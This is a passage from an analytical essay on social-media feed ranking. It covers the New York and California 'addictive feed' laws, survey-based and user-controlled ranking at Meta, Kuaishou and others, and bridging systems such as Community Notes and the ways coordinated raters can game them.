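New York and California each passed a law in 2024 that tries to regulate ranking directly. New York's SAFE for Kids Act forbids platforms to give under-18s an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent, and California's SB 976 has a similar rule. Both laws roughly define a feed as addictive if it recommends or prioritizes user-generated posts based on information about the viewer or her device, with exceptions such as posts from accounts she has asked to follow.

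The legal definitions of an "addictive" feed don't mention engagement, and nobody has to prove that the feed addicts anyone or what the company built it for. The definitions would cover a feed that used a teenager's history to find the posts she had most reason to see, but not a page that showed every teenager the day's angriest posts because those drew the most comments.

New York's act takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalizes the act's rules, which the office proposed in September 2025. California's law at first covered only users a platform knows to be minors, but from January 2027 it requires platforms to check users' ages.

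Companies argue that such laws violate the First Amendment's protection of speech because ordering posts is a form of editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court largely accepted this argument for platforms that apply their own rules about content. A company that demotes posts it considers hateful is making an editorial choice, as a newspaper does. But the majority said it was not ruling on feeds that respond only to how users behave, "without any regard to independent content standards". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, also doubted that an algorithm expresses anything if it simply shows people whatever it predicts they will like.

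The Ninth Circuit relied on this uncertainty in September 2025, when it left most of California's law in place. It held that whether a feed is expressive depends on the facts about that feed, so NetChoice, a trade association, couldn't settle the matter for all its members at once. But the court blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. Google, Meta and TikTok then filed their own lawsuits.

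A company that says its feed expresses its judgment about what is worth seeing strengthens its free speech claim, but under *Anderson* it may lose its section 230 immunity for recommendations. If it says instead that the feed only passes on what users want, it has a better claim to immunity but a weaker free speech claim. The two defenses don't strictly contradict each other, since section 230 may protect editing too, as most appeals courts have held.

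### Which tests come close to the indifference view

| Legal test | What someone must prove | Ranking or interface? |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, article 25 | A design that deceives, manipulates or seriously impairs choice, on purpose or in effect | Interface, and ranking only on a broad reading |
| DSA, articles 27 and 38 | A missing explanation, or no option without profiling | Ranking |
| DSA, articles 34 and 35 | Poor assessment or reduction of a serious risk | Both |
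| AI Act, article 5(1)(a) | A manipulative technique, distorted decisions and likely significant harm | Both, if an AI system is involved |
| KIDS Act, article 9 (proposed) | A design intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors | Mainly interface, with separate rules for recommenders |
| Digital Fairness Act, article 17 (proposed) | A listed kind of feature without a proper off switch | Mainly interface |
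| Negligence in American courts | Careless design or warnings that harmed the plaintiff | Mainly interface, because of section 230 |
| New York and California laws | Personalized ranking for a minor without a parent's consent | Ranking |

None of these tests makes indifference to people's reasons unlawful by itself. The DSA's systemic-risk rules and American negligence law address danger and harm, so they are closer to Graff's account than to Klenk's. The AI Act requires harm as well as manipulation. The New York and California laws, like Klenk's account, focus on how a feed chooses posts, but their test is whether it uses personal data, which is weak evidence of whether it serves the reader's reasons.

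In EU law, the advice on features aimed predominantly at engagement comes closest to Klenk's functional definition of manipulation, because both concern what a feature is for. The "intended" half of article 9 of the KIDS Act is the next closest, but it requires an aim of compulsive or excessive use, and a feed can be indifferent to users' reasons without that aim. Articles 10 and 25 use the word "manipulate" without defining it. A court could adopt Klenk's definition, but it would then have to condemn a great deal of ordinary advertising, so it will more likely look for impaired choices.

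In *Moody*, the Supreme Court declined to rule on feeds that respond only to users' behavior, which are almost exactly the feeds Klenk describes. The match isn't perfect, because a company's content standards may have nothing to do with its users' reasons, as when an owner promotes posts that favor one party. X's feed does more than follow behavior, since it also runs safety checks and filters, and other companies will point to similar rules. To win, they may have to show a court how much such rules change what people see. Judging how indifferent a feed is to users' reasons would require the same evidence.

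## Can a feed be trained on what users say they value?

Several large platforms already ask some users, adults as well as minors, about a post or video they have just seen, which is similar to what the European Commission advises for minors. If engagement ranking goes wrong by ignoring why people react, asking them seems an obvious remedy.

### Adding a question to the formula

Ranking by stated preference usually works like this:

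1. The platform shows a short question, such as "Was this worth your time?", with a small random share of posts.
2. It trains a model on the answers. The model then estimates how any user would answer about any post, including posts nobody has answered a question about.
3. It adds this estimate to the scoring formula with a weight, as it does with predicted likes and comments.

In the earlier invented example, the friend's news (post A) scored 0.60 and the stranger's provocation (post B) scored 1.23. Suppose the platform adds 2 × P(says worthwhile) to the formula, and the model predicts that the user will call post A worthwhile with probability 0.7 and post B with probability 0.2.

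| | Score from predicted engagement | P(says worthwhile) | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.60 + 1.40 = 2.00 |
| Post B | 1.23 | 0.2 | 1.23 + 0.40 = 1.63 |

The friend's news now ranks first, and would do so with any weight above 1.26.

This works only if the model can tell the two posts apart. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, reviewed the public evidence and what platforms' experts reported at the workshop that Milli and her coauthors cite. Five of the seven platforms there already used such surveys. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. A model that weak tends to make predictions close to the average. If it gave post A 0.5 and post B 0.4, the provocation would still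 rank first, by 2.03 to 1.60, and the weight would have to exceed 6.3 to change that.

### Few answers, and not from everyone

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou asks viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" Because the question interrupts people, Kuaishou asks it in only about 0.5 percent of views, and fewer than 2 percent of those asked respond. A million views therefore produce a million records of how long people watched but fewer than 100 answers.

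In ordinary training, the watching data would outweigh users' answers. Kuaishou's engineers therefore trained a small part of the network only on the answers, so that the watching data couldn't change it. They then trained the main ranking model to agree with that part about which of two videos a person would find more satisfying.

The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose a platform asks 1,000 people about the provocation, and 200 of them would call it worthwhile. If one in ten of these 200 answers, but only one in forty of the other 800, the platform receives 20 yeses and 20 noes. It concludes that half of its users value the post, when only a fifth do.

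Meta weights survey answers on Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, to correct for differences in who gets the question and who responds. This works well if, for instance, heavy users answer more often, because Meta can identify them and give each of their answers less weight. It works less well if people's feelings about a video affect whether they answer, since those feelings are what the survey is meant to measure. Kuaishou shows its question only after seven seconds or half the video, so people who swipe away at once can't report that they disliked it.

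Answers also depend on how a question is worded. Experts at the workshop had often found large differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" They also said that people rarely choose anything but 4 or 5 on five-point scales. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives as answers, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

### Satisfaction, time and retention

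Kuaishou tested its model for seven days in two settings, with 5.1 percent of its main traffic. Meta tested its own model on more than 10 million people, according to *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026). Meta surveys viewers about how well a video matches their interests and gives a modest boost to videos with a high predicted match.

| Change compared with the existing ranking | Kuaishou, two settings | Facebook Reels |
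|---|---|---|
| Favorable survey answers | +0.93% and +0.53% | +5.4% |
| Unfavorable survey answers | −0.65% and −1.13% | −6.84% |
| Engagement | Time in the app +0.40% and +0.34% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| Retention | +0.042% and +0.043% over seven days | Rose |

People did say they were happier with what they saw, but each company measured this with the same question it had used to train its model. The improvement may therefore be specific to that question, and a different measure would be needed to find out whether users were more satisfied overall. Li and colleagues treat the extra viewing time as a sign of lasting value to users, but a seven-day test can't establish that, and people also watch more when a feed is hard to stop watching.

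Broader measures of satisfaction rarely change. Facebook's ranking change of January 2018, which political parties said rewarded attacks, raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 percent in one company test, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Other internal analyses found that its effects on satisfaction were barely significant or not significant. But the review also reports that when Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts for 15 days in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12 percent.

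The workshop based its view that survey answers can improve retention on what platforms reported from their own data, and in 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for it. The 2026 results from Meta and Kuaishou provide some. They also suggest that a company can use surveys of what people value without losing users, at least when the survey has a modest influence on the ranking.

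### Does the answer constrain the choice?

The new term in the formula, like P(like), is the probability of a tap. A system that picks whatever raises survey scores still selects content for its effect on users, though it uses a better measure of that effect, so adding the term doesn't by itself clear a feed of Klenk's charge.

Users' answers are a better measure than clicks because someone who answers is judging the post. A man may reply angrily to a provocative post and still say, when asked, that it wasn't worth his time. Such answers give at least a rough idea of how users would have reacted on reflection. Pepp et al.'s test requires that information, and clicks don't provide it.

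But people can be wrong about what a video has given them. In the earlier back-pain example, suppose 80 percent of viewers call the miracle cure worthwhile as soon as it ends, and 60 percent say the same of the physiotherapist's explanation. A month later, with their backs still hurting, they might rate the explanation higher. Kuaishou deliberately asks about the immediate experience, which Li and colleagues contrast with questionnaires about longer-term interests or underlying values. A feed trained on answers about the immediate experience would promote the miracle cure.

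As with search engines and clicks, whether users' reasons constrain the feed also depends on why the company wants their answers. Suppose an engineer finds that a larger "yes" button produces 5 percent more yeses, though people value the posts no more than before. If the company counts this as an improvement, it is treating the answers as one more reaction to collect, whereas if it rejects the change for that reason, it is using them as evidence of what people value.

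In a footnote to the 2023 article on transparency, Klenk suggests that the aim of revealing reasons needn't be an influencer's only or main motive, but it should be robust, so that the influencer would choose the same means in a range of circumstances. A company with a robust concern for what users value would keep the survey term even if it reduced viewing time. The published tests of Meta and Kuaishou can't show whether either company would do this, because satisfaction and engagement rose together.

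A YouTube experiment in the review comes closer. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style", watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. A company that judged such changes after three weeks would have dropped this one. YouTube evidently waited longer, but it may still have cared mainly about watch time.

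*Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) offers less encouraging evidence. It reports a method for correcting bias in satisfaction data, tested on top of Kuaishou's survey-trained model and one other. The "user satisfaction metrics" in its live tests were retention, time in the app, watch time, video views, likes, follows, forwards and comments. The tests therefore judged the method by the kind of signals whose weaknesses the survey data was supposed to correct.

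Companies can also choose a survey question for the results it will produce. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Demoting misinformation may be a good idea, but a company that chooses its question this way isn't asking to learn what people think.

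### Buttons and defaults

Users can also volunteer what they want through controls such as "not interested." Unlike surveys, which go to a random sample, these controls are always available to anyone who looks for them.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls in 2022 using data shared by tens of thousands of volunteers. "Don't recommend channel" had more effect than the dislike button, but neither fully prevented unwanted recommendations. Some people had resorted to logging out or opening new accounts. Participants said they had watched videos they didn't want more of as guilty pleasures, because of misleading titles, or by accident. Mozilla proposed that YouTube give users' feedback more weight than watch time.

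X only subtracts points for "not interested", but Instagram treats part of the feedback as a rule. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, choosing "Not interested" stops recommendations from that author, while the system merely "will attempt to demote" similar posts. The rule makes the user's judgment decisive, which is what Klenk looks for, but only for one author.

Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of their users use any ranking control other than following accounts. Defaults have far more influence. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a Massachusetts lawsuit, 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35 percent left them hidden when Meta hid them by default.

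A platform can still learn from the few users who give feedback. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on taps on the X that removes a post from the feed, and used it to predict what everyone else would dislike. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3 percent and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 percent. Some people abuse feedback buttons, for example by reporting posts from accounts they want to silence, so platforms limit how much any one person's reports count.

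Stray and colleagues point out that feeling in control differs from having control. They cite research in which placebo controls, which do nothing, may make users more satisfied, and other research in which people didn't notice the large effects of controls that worked. A company that adopts whatever raises satisfaction scores might therefore keep a placebo and remove a control that works. On Klenk's view, a placebo control is also clearly manipulative, because it can't be there to help anyone act on their reasons.

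Users can also be given a choice among whole algorithms, as on Bluesky or, in a limited form, under EU law. In 2022, researchers at Twitter estimated that between one and ten percent of users opted out of its algorithmic feed. People who choose an engagement-ranked feed, knowing how it works, have less to complain about, but their consent doesn't change how the feed picks posts. A smoker who hires a hypnotist has agreed to an influence that doesn't work by showing her reasons to quit. On Klenk's definition it would presumably still be manipulation, though hardly anyone would call it wrong.

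### Telling the feed in words

Since early 2026, several companies have let users describe in writing what they want to see. On Threads, Meta's rival to X, a user can ask for more or less of a topic by posting a request that begins with "Dear Algo". People can also repost someone else's request to try out that person's preferences (Meta, *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*, 2026). Small (2026), in *Threads Turns ‘Dear Algo’ Meme Into Official Feature*, reports that a request lasts three days.

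Facebook followed in October with a chatbot prompt that adjusts the main feed and Reels. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that when someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may now also ask what they liked or disliked about the post. This comes closer to asking for reasons than anything else a large platform has announced. A user who commented on a provocative post can say whether she did so because it insulted her or because she found the question worth arguing about and wants more like it.

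The effect then depends on what the platform does with the request. Trattner (2026) notes in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that Meta combines such instructions with its existing signals. Suppose the user in the invented example asks for fewer provocations from strangers, and the platform subtracts 0.5 from the score of every such post. Without the survey term, post B falls from 1.23 to 0.73 and still ranks above her friend's news at 0.60. If the platform instead treats her request as a rule, it removes post B.

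Trattner, who studies news recommenders, imagines someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps returning to the illness. Trattner argues that if the reader asks for a pause, it should last as long as she specified, even if she reads one more article about the illness. Requests to "show less" could remain adaptable as long as the platform makes clear what they mean. Otherwise the feed goes back to learning from her behavior, which she was trying to correct. The company also decides which requests to accept. When a reporter tried to add "ads" to Instagram's list of things to see less of, the app returned an error, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*.

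Independent tools go further. Bonsai, built by researchers at Princeton, lets people describe their ideal feed in plain English. A language model then suggests accounts, hashtags and feeds, and the user edits the list. Princeton Computer Science's *What happens when social media users take back control?* explains that Bonsai can run only on open networks such as Bluesky and Mastodon, which give outside developers access to their data. DiResta and Kramer's *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (2026) presents MySky, a Bluesky feed that shows users how it works and lets them change it. Substack, a newsletter platform, added controls in October for video, long articles and muted keywords. Its *You told us you wanted more control over your feed* (2026) describes a feed built to lead people to writers they will subscribe to, rather than to keep them scrolling. Subscribing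 usually takes more thought than scrolling, but the feed is still built to produce a behavior that earns Substack money.

A platform that only carries out a user's instructions aims at no effect beyond the one she chose, so it doesn't meet the first condition of Klenk's definition. That reasoning doesn't cover whatever her instructions leave open. If she asks for dogs and football, and the platform ranks the dog and football posts by predicted comments, it is indifferent to her reasons in how it orders them.

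A user's instructions may also exclude something she has reason to see. The Princeton example includes a request for nothing "distressing or political", and a feed that followed it strictly would leave out a flood warning for the user's own street. Stray and his coauthors raise the harder case of a user who asks for dieting videos when the platform can infer that she has an eating disorder. If research indicates that such videos harm people with eating disorders, may the platform refuse her request, or must it?

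General descriptions may also be less informative than they seem. In the MovieLens study, summaries of a member's earlier guesses about her ratings couldn't replace her guess about the film in question. *You Know What You Will Like* therefore recommends asking about the items the system is currently choosing between. Asking is feasible for a two-hour film but hardly feasible for 35 posts at a time.

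### Explanations chosen because they work

A platform can give users its reasons for showing them a post, for example with a "Why am I seeing this?" button, instead of asking for theirs. An accurate explanation can help someone decide how much attention the post deserves, but Klenk argues that it can also manipulate them.

Klenk was responding to an argument by Hao Wang about FICO, the credit score that more than 90 percent of American lenders use. FICO publishes its criteria, such as paying bills on time. According to Wang, people come to regard these criteria as natural and stop asking whether the system is fair, which serves the lenders. Wang concludes that transparency can manipulate people by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Klenk rejects this argument for that conclusion, partly because following norms is an ordinary human trait and partly because an unfair scoring system would be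 no better if its owner kept it secret.

Klenk thinks that whether a company manipulates people when it explains its algorithm depends on why it chose that form of explanation. A company that makes a short video instead of publishing a text is manipulating people if it chose the video because it expects to win favor, but not if it did so because people will understand the video better. Its motive for being open at all is a separate matter, so a company that explains its feed only because EU law requires it can still choose the clearest way to do so.

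Klenk's verdict on facts published only to satisfy a regulator therefore seems too quick, because a company that expects only the regulator to read a notice isn't trying to influence users with it.

The problem is more serious when a company tests its explanations. Suppose the provocation ranks first mainly because of the comment the user is likely to write, and the platform tries out two notes, with invented results:

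| Note under the post | Users who then leave the app |
|---|---|
| "People who share your interests are discussing this" | 3% |
| "We expect you to reply to this" | 5% |

Both notes may be true, and the company keeps the one that loses fewer users. On Klenk's view, the chosen note is manipulative even though it is accurate. It also omits the fact that would help her most, which is that the system predicts she will respond to the bait.

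Real platforms have found that explanations can increase use. One told the workshop that notes such as "person X also clicked Y" increased retention, engagement and the exploration of new content, which it attributed to their social nature. Such a note can reveal a reason to read an article, because a friend's interest is some evidence that it is worth reading. Under Klenk's robustness criterion, the platform would have to be willing to keep the note even if it reduced clicks.

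An accurate explanation may not be enough to help users either. Klenk cites a study in which telling people that an advertisement was personalized did not significantly change their decisions. A company that wanted to reveal reasons would therefore have to study how users interpret its explanations and use the findings to make them clearer. It would also learn from the same research how to make them more soothing.

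## Does ranking by agreement across divides respect users' reasons?

A platform can learn what one user values from surveys and written requests. Bridging-based ranking instead favors items approved by people who usually disagree. The main proposal is *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023), which calls for ranking that increases mutual understanding and trust across divides. Ovadya and Thorburn object that engagement ranking puts a post high in a user's feed if similar users liked it, whatever everyone else thought of it. Polis, software that Taiwan has used for public consultations, works similarly to bridging-based ranking. It groups participants by how they vote on one another's comments and shows how much support each comment has in each group.

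### Nine hundred against one hundred

Suppose 1,000 people rate two notes, which are short corrections users have proposed for a misleading post. The raters include 900 people from one political side and 100 from the other.

| | Approval among the 900 | Approval among the 100 | All raters | Both sides weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 80% | 20% | 74% | 50% |
| Note 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

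A plain average favors Note 1, and the small side can barely change that. Even if all 100 people on that side rejected Note 1, it would still have 72 percent support. Giving the two sides equal weight favors Note 2, because its support doesn't depend on which side is larger.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Equal weighting simplifies what the best-known bridging system does. Twitter began testing Community Notes, then called Birdwatch, in January 2021. Volunteers write notes on posts and rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An early version recommended a note if 84 percent of its ratings were favorable, which a large or well-organized group could bring about by itself. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that Twitter built to replace this rule:

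predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Ratings count as 1, 0.5 or 0. The software finds the values that best reproduce the ratings, with a penalty on large values so that a handful of ratings can't produce an extreme score. It represents each rater's viewpoint as a single number, based on how that person has rated other notes. It has no information about anyone's party and uses no fixed groups.

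The two invented notes fit the formula if we assume an overall mean of 0.5, raters of average leniency, and viewpoints of +1 for the large side and −1 for the small one. Note 1 then has a general helpfulness of 0 and a viewpoint of 0.3, so its predicted ratings are 0.8 from the large side and 0.2 from the small one. Note 2 has a general helpfulness of 0.1 and a viewpoint of 0, so its predicted rating is 0.6 from both sides.

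Only the third term, the note's general helpfulness, decides whether the public sees the note. The overall mean is the same for every note, and leniency describes the rater. The product at the end accounts for the approval a note gets because it suits one side, so a note that pleases 900 allies and annoys 100 opponents is assigned a strong viewpoint and no general helpfulness. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the third term typically has to exceed 0.40. Both invented notes fall far short of that. With these numbers, a note would need more than 90 percent approval on both sides, though the percentages don't carry over exactly to the real system.

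Film sites have used the same kind of model to predict which films each member will enjoy, and the useful part for them is the term that matches films to tastes. Community Notes estimates how well a note matches each reader's views so that it can exclude that match from the note's score, which is therefore the same for all readers.

### Few notes, and late

The notes that pass seem to help. In survey experiments with representative samples of Twitter users, Wojcik and his coauthors found that seeing a note made people less likely to agree with a misleading claim. People of different political affiliations also found the notes the model selected more helpful than those selected by the 84 percent rule. On Twitter, people who saw notes on posts were significantly less likely to share those posts.

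But few notes pass. By January 2025, contributors had proposed 1.85 million notes on X, and only 7.9 percent had "helpful" status, although about 60 percent of all ratings were favorable. Another 88.1 percent were still waiting for enough agreement. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026), an opinion from the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, cites a study of misleading posts on X for which somebody had proposed an accurate note. Users never saw the note in 74 percent of these cases. One study it cites found that notes appeared 65.7 hours after the post on average, and another put the average delay at 26 hours. Most of a viral post's viewers have seen it by then.

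Meta adopted X's open-source algorithm in 2025, when it ended its partnership with professional fact-checkers in the United States. By September 2026 its program had more than 1.4 million contributors, who had published just over 50,000 notes. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates this as 0.036 notes per contributor. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, checked Instagram posts that the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0 percent carried a note, compared with 20.5 percent of such posts on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as its fact-checkers did, and that its program is younger than X's.

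Both figures can be right, because volunteers and professionals choose different posts. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis examined 6,519 notes that Meta published in the month before the 2026 midterm elections. About a quarter were about American politics, and some corrected politicians, which Meta's fact-checkers had not been allowed to do. But many notes offered opinions or unnecessary context. Raters who usually disagree had approved these too, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that a note gives readers a reason to doubt the post.

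Software can speed up the writing of notes. According to Indicator, the publication Mantzarlis writes for, eight AI bots now write half of X's notes. Each of those notes still needs approval from raters who usually disagree with each other, and most of them don't get it.

### Faking agreement and breaking it

Rewarding agreement between opponents gives people an incentive to fake it. Selvam and his coauthors, several of whom work on Community Notes, calculated how many extra ratings from coordinated accounts would push a poorly rated note over the threshold. Among notes with below-median scores and at least ten ratings, fewer than ten more would be enough for up to 10.7 percent. The calculation covers only the core model, not X's other safeguards, and X has since changed its algorithm to make such manipulation harder.

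Breaking agreement can take even less skill. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate down a note on one of the channel's own posts, a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note lost its "helpful" status after about a day. CJR found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another, but couldn't show that an appeal had caused a particular note to disappear.

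The invented example shows why such appeals might work. If 40 of the 60 people on the small side who approved Note 2 change their ratings, its plain average falls only from 60 to 56 percent, but its equally weighted average falls to 40 percent. Giving a small side more influence also gives more influence to any organized group within it. In simulations for *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), dishonest raters who rejected helpful notes of one political leaning could suppress all of those notes once they made up about 20 percent of raters, without affecting other notes.

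### From notes to feeds

Community Notes chooses which notes to show, but it doesn't change how the feed ranks posts. On Meta's platforms, a note doesn't reduce how many people see the post. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) reports that X began asking some contributors to rate ordinary posts, to find those that people with different perspectives like. But Social Media Today reports that these ratings would not affect a post's reach, and the scoring formula X published in 2026 is still based on the individual viewer's predicted reactions.

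The best evidence on bridging in feeds therefore comes from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month experiment in which Stray and colleagues found a small average drop in polarization. Its five rankings worked quite differently. The table gives effects in standard deviations.

| Ranking | What it did | Change in affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed, for example, compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
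| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and also lowered insults, outrage and the like | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which, for example, liberals took conservative positions | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources of varied politics | −0.044 |

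Only Diverse Approval ranked by agreement across a divide, and it relied on a language model to predict whether an average Republican and an average Democrat would find a post valuable, interesting and engaging. Each ranking had only about 1,300 to 1,450 users and all five estimates pointed the same way, so the experiment doesn't show that ranking by agreement works worse than the other rankings. It also doesn't yet show that this approach works. Ranking hostile posts lower, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X, may matter more than ranking agreeable ones higher.

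Diverse Approval was also the only ranking that reduced the time people spent on X. Ovadya and Thorburn expect this conflict with engagement, which makes companies less likely to adopt the ranking by choice. Across all five rankings, participants' trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, but their empathy for the other side and their support for partisan violence didn't change significantly.

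### Is agreement evidence of a good reason?

When opposing raters agree that a note is helpful, that is evidence that it offers reasons many people can accept. Loyalty can't easily explain the agreement, so something in the note probably does, such as a good source or a clear explanation. Similarly, a judge has good grounds to accept a fact that the lawyers on both sides accept, because neither side is likely to do the other a favor. The raters' agreement is weaker evidence than the lawyers', since opponents can share a mistake.

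Community Notes therefore does well on the indifference view. A note is meant to tell readers why a post may mislead them, and it appears because people with different views judged that it does this well. On Meta's version, contributors must supply a link that supports the note, and raters pick a reason for their rating, such as that the note is easy to understand. Mantzarlis says Meta dismissed its fact-checkers to appease the Trump administration. Even if he is right about Meta's motive, the rule still selects each note for its helpfulness.

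This verdict doesn't carry over to a bridging feed. If the feed counts likes, it still selects posts for the reactions they get, though from a wider audience. Ovadya and Thorburn themselves warn that puppy videos could collect approval from all sides without improving political discussion. Suppose 90 percent of both sides like a puppy video, while 70 percent of one side and 40 percent of the other like a careful explanation of a new tax. If both sides count equally, the video scores 90 and the explanation 55. Diverse Approval limited this problem by replacing political posts only with other political posts, but a bland political post can still outrank an informative one.

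The goal of bridging raises a second problem. A platform that promotes whatever makes people feel warmer toward their opponents chooses posts for their effect. On Klenk's view that is manipulative even if the effect is good, just as the school board manipulates its pupils into eating vegetables. In the published version of *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn accept that it is an open question whether bridging can respect people's agency and avoid manipulating them. They reply that a similar argument might apply to any system that allocates attention, but if Klenk is right, it doesn't apply to a chronological feed. They also reply that engagement ranking rarely faces this much scrutiny, which is fair but shows only that bridging may be the better of the two systems. I think a platform could better answer the charge by choosing posts that opponents judge informative and measuring warmth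 only afterward, to check for harm.

### Minorities and individual readers

Suppose a minority is right about a popular remedy. A note explains that the remedy doesn't work, and 90 percent of the 100 approve of the note but only 20 percent of the 900 do. The note gets 27 percent in a plain average and 55 percent with equal weighting, so bridging treats a correct minority much better than majority voting does. But the vaguer Note 2 still beats it, and the large side can keep the correction from appearing for as long as it refuses to believe it. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told Mantzarlis she worries that the most polarizing claims will go without notes.

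Minorities that don't form a side in the model are worse off. The Oversight Board points out that X's algorithm measures disagreement along a single line, which may not be the one that matters. An expert it consulted suggested that in some countries raters might divide mainly over a soccer star. Suppose a linguistic minority makes up a tenth of each political side, and a note spreads a prejudice about it. If nobody in the minority approves of the note and 90 percent of everyone else does, 81 percent of each side approves, and the note appears to have broad support across the divide. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that prejudice can unite left and right, and suggest further constraints on which agreements a system should reward. Those constraints would have to come from some standard other than agreement.

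Agreement among other people also doesn't show what a particular reader has reason to see. This is a serious problem for a feed but a minor one for a note, which appears under a post she is already reading. She has reason to hear about a friend's new job even though no political opponents have rated the news, so a bridging score could only be one term in a formula that also includes relevance to her. A voter choosing between two candidates needs to know what they disagree about, and a feed that rewards common ground may rank that information lower.

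Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, objected to an earlier version of Ovadya's proposal on democratic grounds. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that conflict, even destructive conflict, can drive social change. They reply that bridging is meant to make conflict constructive, without ending it or moving everybody to the center, and that the people affected should ideally decide where to use it, for example through citizens' assemblies.

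Whether a feed meets this standard depends largely on what its raters judge. If they rate whether they agree with a post, the voter will see little of what divides the candidates. If they rate whether the post makes its case fairly, a strong argument for either candidate can score well with people who will vote for the other.
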